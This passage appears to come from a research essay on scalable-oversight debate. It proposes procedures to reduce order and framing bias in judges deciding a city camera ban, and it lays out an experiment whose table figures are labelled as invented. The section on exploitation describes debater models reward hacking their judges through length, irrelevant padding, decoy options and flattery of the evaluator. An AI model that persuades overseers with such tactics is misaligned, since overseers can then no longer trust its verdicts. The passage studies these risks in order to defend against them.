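The debaters have already supplied most of the counterarguments. Each judge writes down two reasons against the side they lean towards. One must be the opposing debater's strongest point, and the other something neither debater mentioned. A judge who favours the ban might write that it would hinder searches for missing children, and that the city could allow the cameras for those searches alone. Koriat and colleagues found that writing a contradicting reason improved calibration, and Sanna and colleagues found that asking for ten reasons backfired. But Koriat's participants answered general-knowledge questions, and neither experiment measured an order effect.

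The next step is to show judges both wordings of a claim. Suppose the debater against the ban says that the cameras would find 30 of every 100 missing people. A neutral person adds that they would fail to find 70, and the judges consider both descriptions. The judges are given the second description because Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instruction to think of it oneself had no detectable effect, while framing effects shrank when Druckman showed people both wordings. This works only for claims that have an exact equivalent, and "public safety tool" and "mass surveillance" have none.

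Each judge then answers two versions of the question, some minutes apart: whether the city should ban police use of the cameras, and whether the city should allow it. A judge who says yes to both or no to both sees the conflict and can revise the answers or keep them, as in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment.

This goes furthest beyond the evidence, because that experiment was about retirement investments. A judge might reasonably refuse both to ban the cameras and to allow them, believing that the decision belongs to the national parliament. People may also hide a conflict by repeating their first answer. With model judges, researchers can give each version of the question to a fresh copy of the model and show both answers to a third copy.

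Finally, each judge gives the evaluator a verdict, the strongest argument for each side as the judge understood it, and the reason for the verdict. The focus on reasoning follows the research on process accountability that O'Brien describes, since the council has no results to score. The judges do not meet before they vote, because discussion added nothing in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments. The council should also count every vote equally, however confident the judge is. Confidence was some guide to accuracy in those experiments, but in a dispute about privacy it may only show how strongly someone feels.

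### How debaters could exploit the procedure

A debater that trains against judges will learn whatever persuades them, including how to exploit any weakness that a remedy creates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions in front of a weaker model judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, and the judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for longer than when the model trained without a critic. But the limits also prevented the critic from explaining some of its objections properly.

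Accountable judges may be vulnerable to irrelevant padding even under a word limit. Suppose the debater for the ban shows that the cameras often lead police to stop innocent people. The other debater cannot refute this, so it mentions the height of the cameras, the size of the control room and the manufacturer's other customers. A judge who feels obliged to consider everything may then give less weight to the wrongful stops, much as accountable students gave less weight to Robert's study hours once they knew he played tennis. The critic in the mathematics experiment exploited a liking for length, but this does not show that debaters would discover this subtler tactic.

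A debater could also add a weak option to make its own proposal look better. The debater against the ban might propose that police use the cameras only with a court's permission, then describe a second scheme with identical rules that costs twice as much. This would exploit the attraction effect, which Simonson found was stronger among people who expected to justify their choices. The council could prevent this tactic by fixing the options before the debate, but that would exclude any good compromise a debater thought of later.

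A debater can exploit accountability most directly by suggesting what the evaluator wants to hear, for example by saying that any responsible auditor would ask why the city took such a risk. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, model debaters were told that the judge had a character at odds with the position they normally favoured, and they often chose to defend the position that would suit the judge. The real judge had no such character, so the experiment does not show that flattery wins. Rahman and colleagues gave model judges the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about those beliefs and 77.3% when they did not, so the debaters' knowledge did not visibly reduce accuracy.

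Hiding the evaluator's opinion from the debaters protects a single debate but may not be enough over a long training run. If the evaluator's reviews affect which debater wins, the debaters can learn the evaluator's preferences from thousands of results. Using several evaluators who disagree would make this harder.

Debaters can exploit even the request for counterarguments. The debater for the ban could volunteer two minor drawbacks, such as the cost of taking the cameras down. A judge who leans towards the ban can copy these out as reasons against it and feel that they have considered the other side. The procedure therefore asks for the opponent's strongest point, and the evaluator should check that judges have supplied it.

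Judges might resist rhetorical tactics if they noticed them. Liu and colleagues added padding, jargon, fallacies or anchoring to one side of debates about detective stories, and this moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side on average. The estimate for padding alone was 11.1 points but not statistically significant. The researchers had kept only tactics that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may shift verdicts less.

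Participants who correctly identified the manipulative side decided in its favor 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the rest. But Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation after the verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be quicker to call it manipulative. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulative side, so the council should not count on judges to notice manipulation.

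### Conflicts between the steps

A rating before the debate would show whether the speeches changed anyone's mind, which is one reason Rahman, Carro and their colleagues collected one. It would also give judges a position to defend. The procedure for the city leaves out this rating, so the council cannot tell whether a judge was persuaded or favoured the ban all along. To test the effect of an early rating, the council could ask a random third of the judges for one. If speaking order affects their verdicts more than the other judges' verdicts, early ratings are doing harm.

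Letting the debaters see how the judge is leaning involves a similar trade-off. Michael and colleagues' debaters could use the judge's probabilities to address real doubts, but a debater trained to win could also use them to learn which irrelevant remarks swayed the judge. Hiding the probabilities may do little harm to accuracy, since Khan and colleagues' judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

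Requiring judges to give reasons may discourage lazy compromises, as Simonson's results suggest, but it also favours considerations that are easy to explain in writing. The number of wrongful stops, for example, is easier to cite than residents' unease about being watched on the way to work, although that unease may be what many of them care about most.

The council could test whether this matters by asking some judges for an anonymous verdict without reasons. If 60% of them favoured the ban, compared with 45% of the judges who had to explain themselves, the demand for reasons would have changed the outcome. The comparison would not show which group had judged better, because the anonymous judges might have thought less carefully, or the others might have dropped a good reason they could not defend.

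Accountability also interferes with the step in which judges see their conflicting answers. A judge who expects the evaluator to read about a conflict has a motive to remove it, even if the two questions really differ. So the evaluator should see only how many judges had a conflict and how many left it unresolved, unless a judge chooses to explain one. This protects the judges but makes it harder for the evaluator to examine their reasoning.

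Feedback and pay are even harder to adapt. Liu and colleagues paid judges an extra 50 cents for naming the real culprit, but the council can't reward correct answers when there is no right answer. Paying judges for agreeing with the evaluator, or telling them afterwards whether they had agreed, would teach them to conform. The council could instead pay them for describing both sides accurately, and let each debater confirm that the judge had understood its case.

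All these steps would lengthen a session, which took about 11 minutes in Rahman and colleagues' experiment without any of them. Judges who are tired by the final step may leave conflicts unresolved, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants may have done. This is a practical reason to test one remedy at a time before combining them.

### An experiment with order, wording and one remedy

Early accountability is a sensible remedy to test first, because it has some experimental support against both primacy and recency. Researchers could prepare 20 debates about whether a city should ban a particular technology. If the two sides write their speeches simultaneously, researchers can reverse the order of the speeches without changing a word. Twenty debates would be a broader basis than the four stories in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

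Each judge would read one debate. The researchers would randomly decide whether to put the case for the ban first or second in every round, whether to present the central figure as successes (30 people found) or failures (70 not found), and whether to tell the judge beforehand that they would have to answer to an evaluator. This makes eight groups, all with the same minimum reading time. Judges would give a verdict before writing an explanation, and those who were not accountable would submit the explanation anonymously.

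The main outcome would be how much accountability reduces the order gap, averaged over the two wordings. These invented figures show the share of judges who favour a ban.

| | Case for the ban first | Case for the ban second | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not accountable, successes | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Not accountable, failures | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Accountable, successes | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
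| Accountable, failures | 66% | 62% | 4 points |

Accountability reduces the order gap by 8 points here. With 625 judges in each group, or 5,000 in total, the standard error of that reduction is about 2.8 points if the effect is similar across the debates. A true reduction of 8 points would be statistically significant about four times in five. The judges would cost $22,500 at the rate Liu and colleagues paid, which was $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes.

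The researchers should say in advance what would count as failure. Accountability would fail if the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the order effect included zero. It would also fail if it replaced a 12-point advantage for the first speaker with a 12-point advantage for the second, even though that change would be large and statistically significant.

In the invented results, accountability passes both tests, but two other figures also change. The gap between the two wordings grows from 12 points to 16, although that change could easily be chance. Average support for a ban rises from 50% to 56%, which is much too large to be chance with this many judges. The accountable judges may have thought harder, or they may have guessed that the evaluator wanted a ban. The researchers should ask them at the end what they thought the evaluator preferred.

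Accountability could also shrink the order gap by making judges less responsive to the whole debate. To test this, the researchers could show another 2,500 judges, half of them accountable, the same debates without the strongest argument for the ban. Removing that argument should lower support for the ban. If support fell by 15 points among judges who were not accountable but by only 5 among those who were, accountability would have made judges less sensitive to good arguments, and the researchers should count that as a failure even if the order gap shrank.

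Researchers could run the same experiment on AI judges, with a fresh copy reading each of the eight versions. They would need more debates rather than more judges, because copies of one model are not independent.
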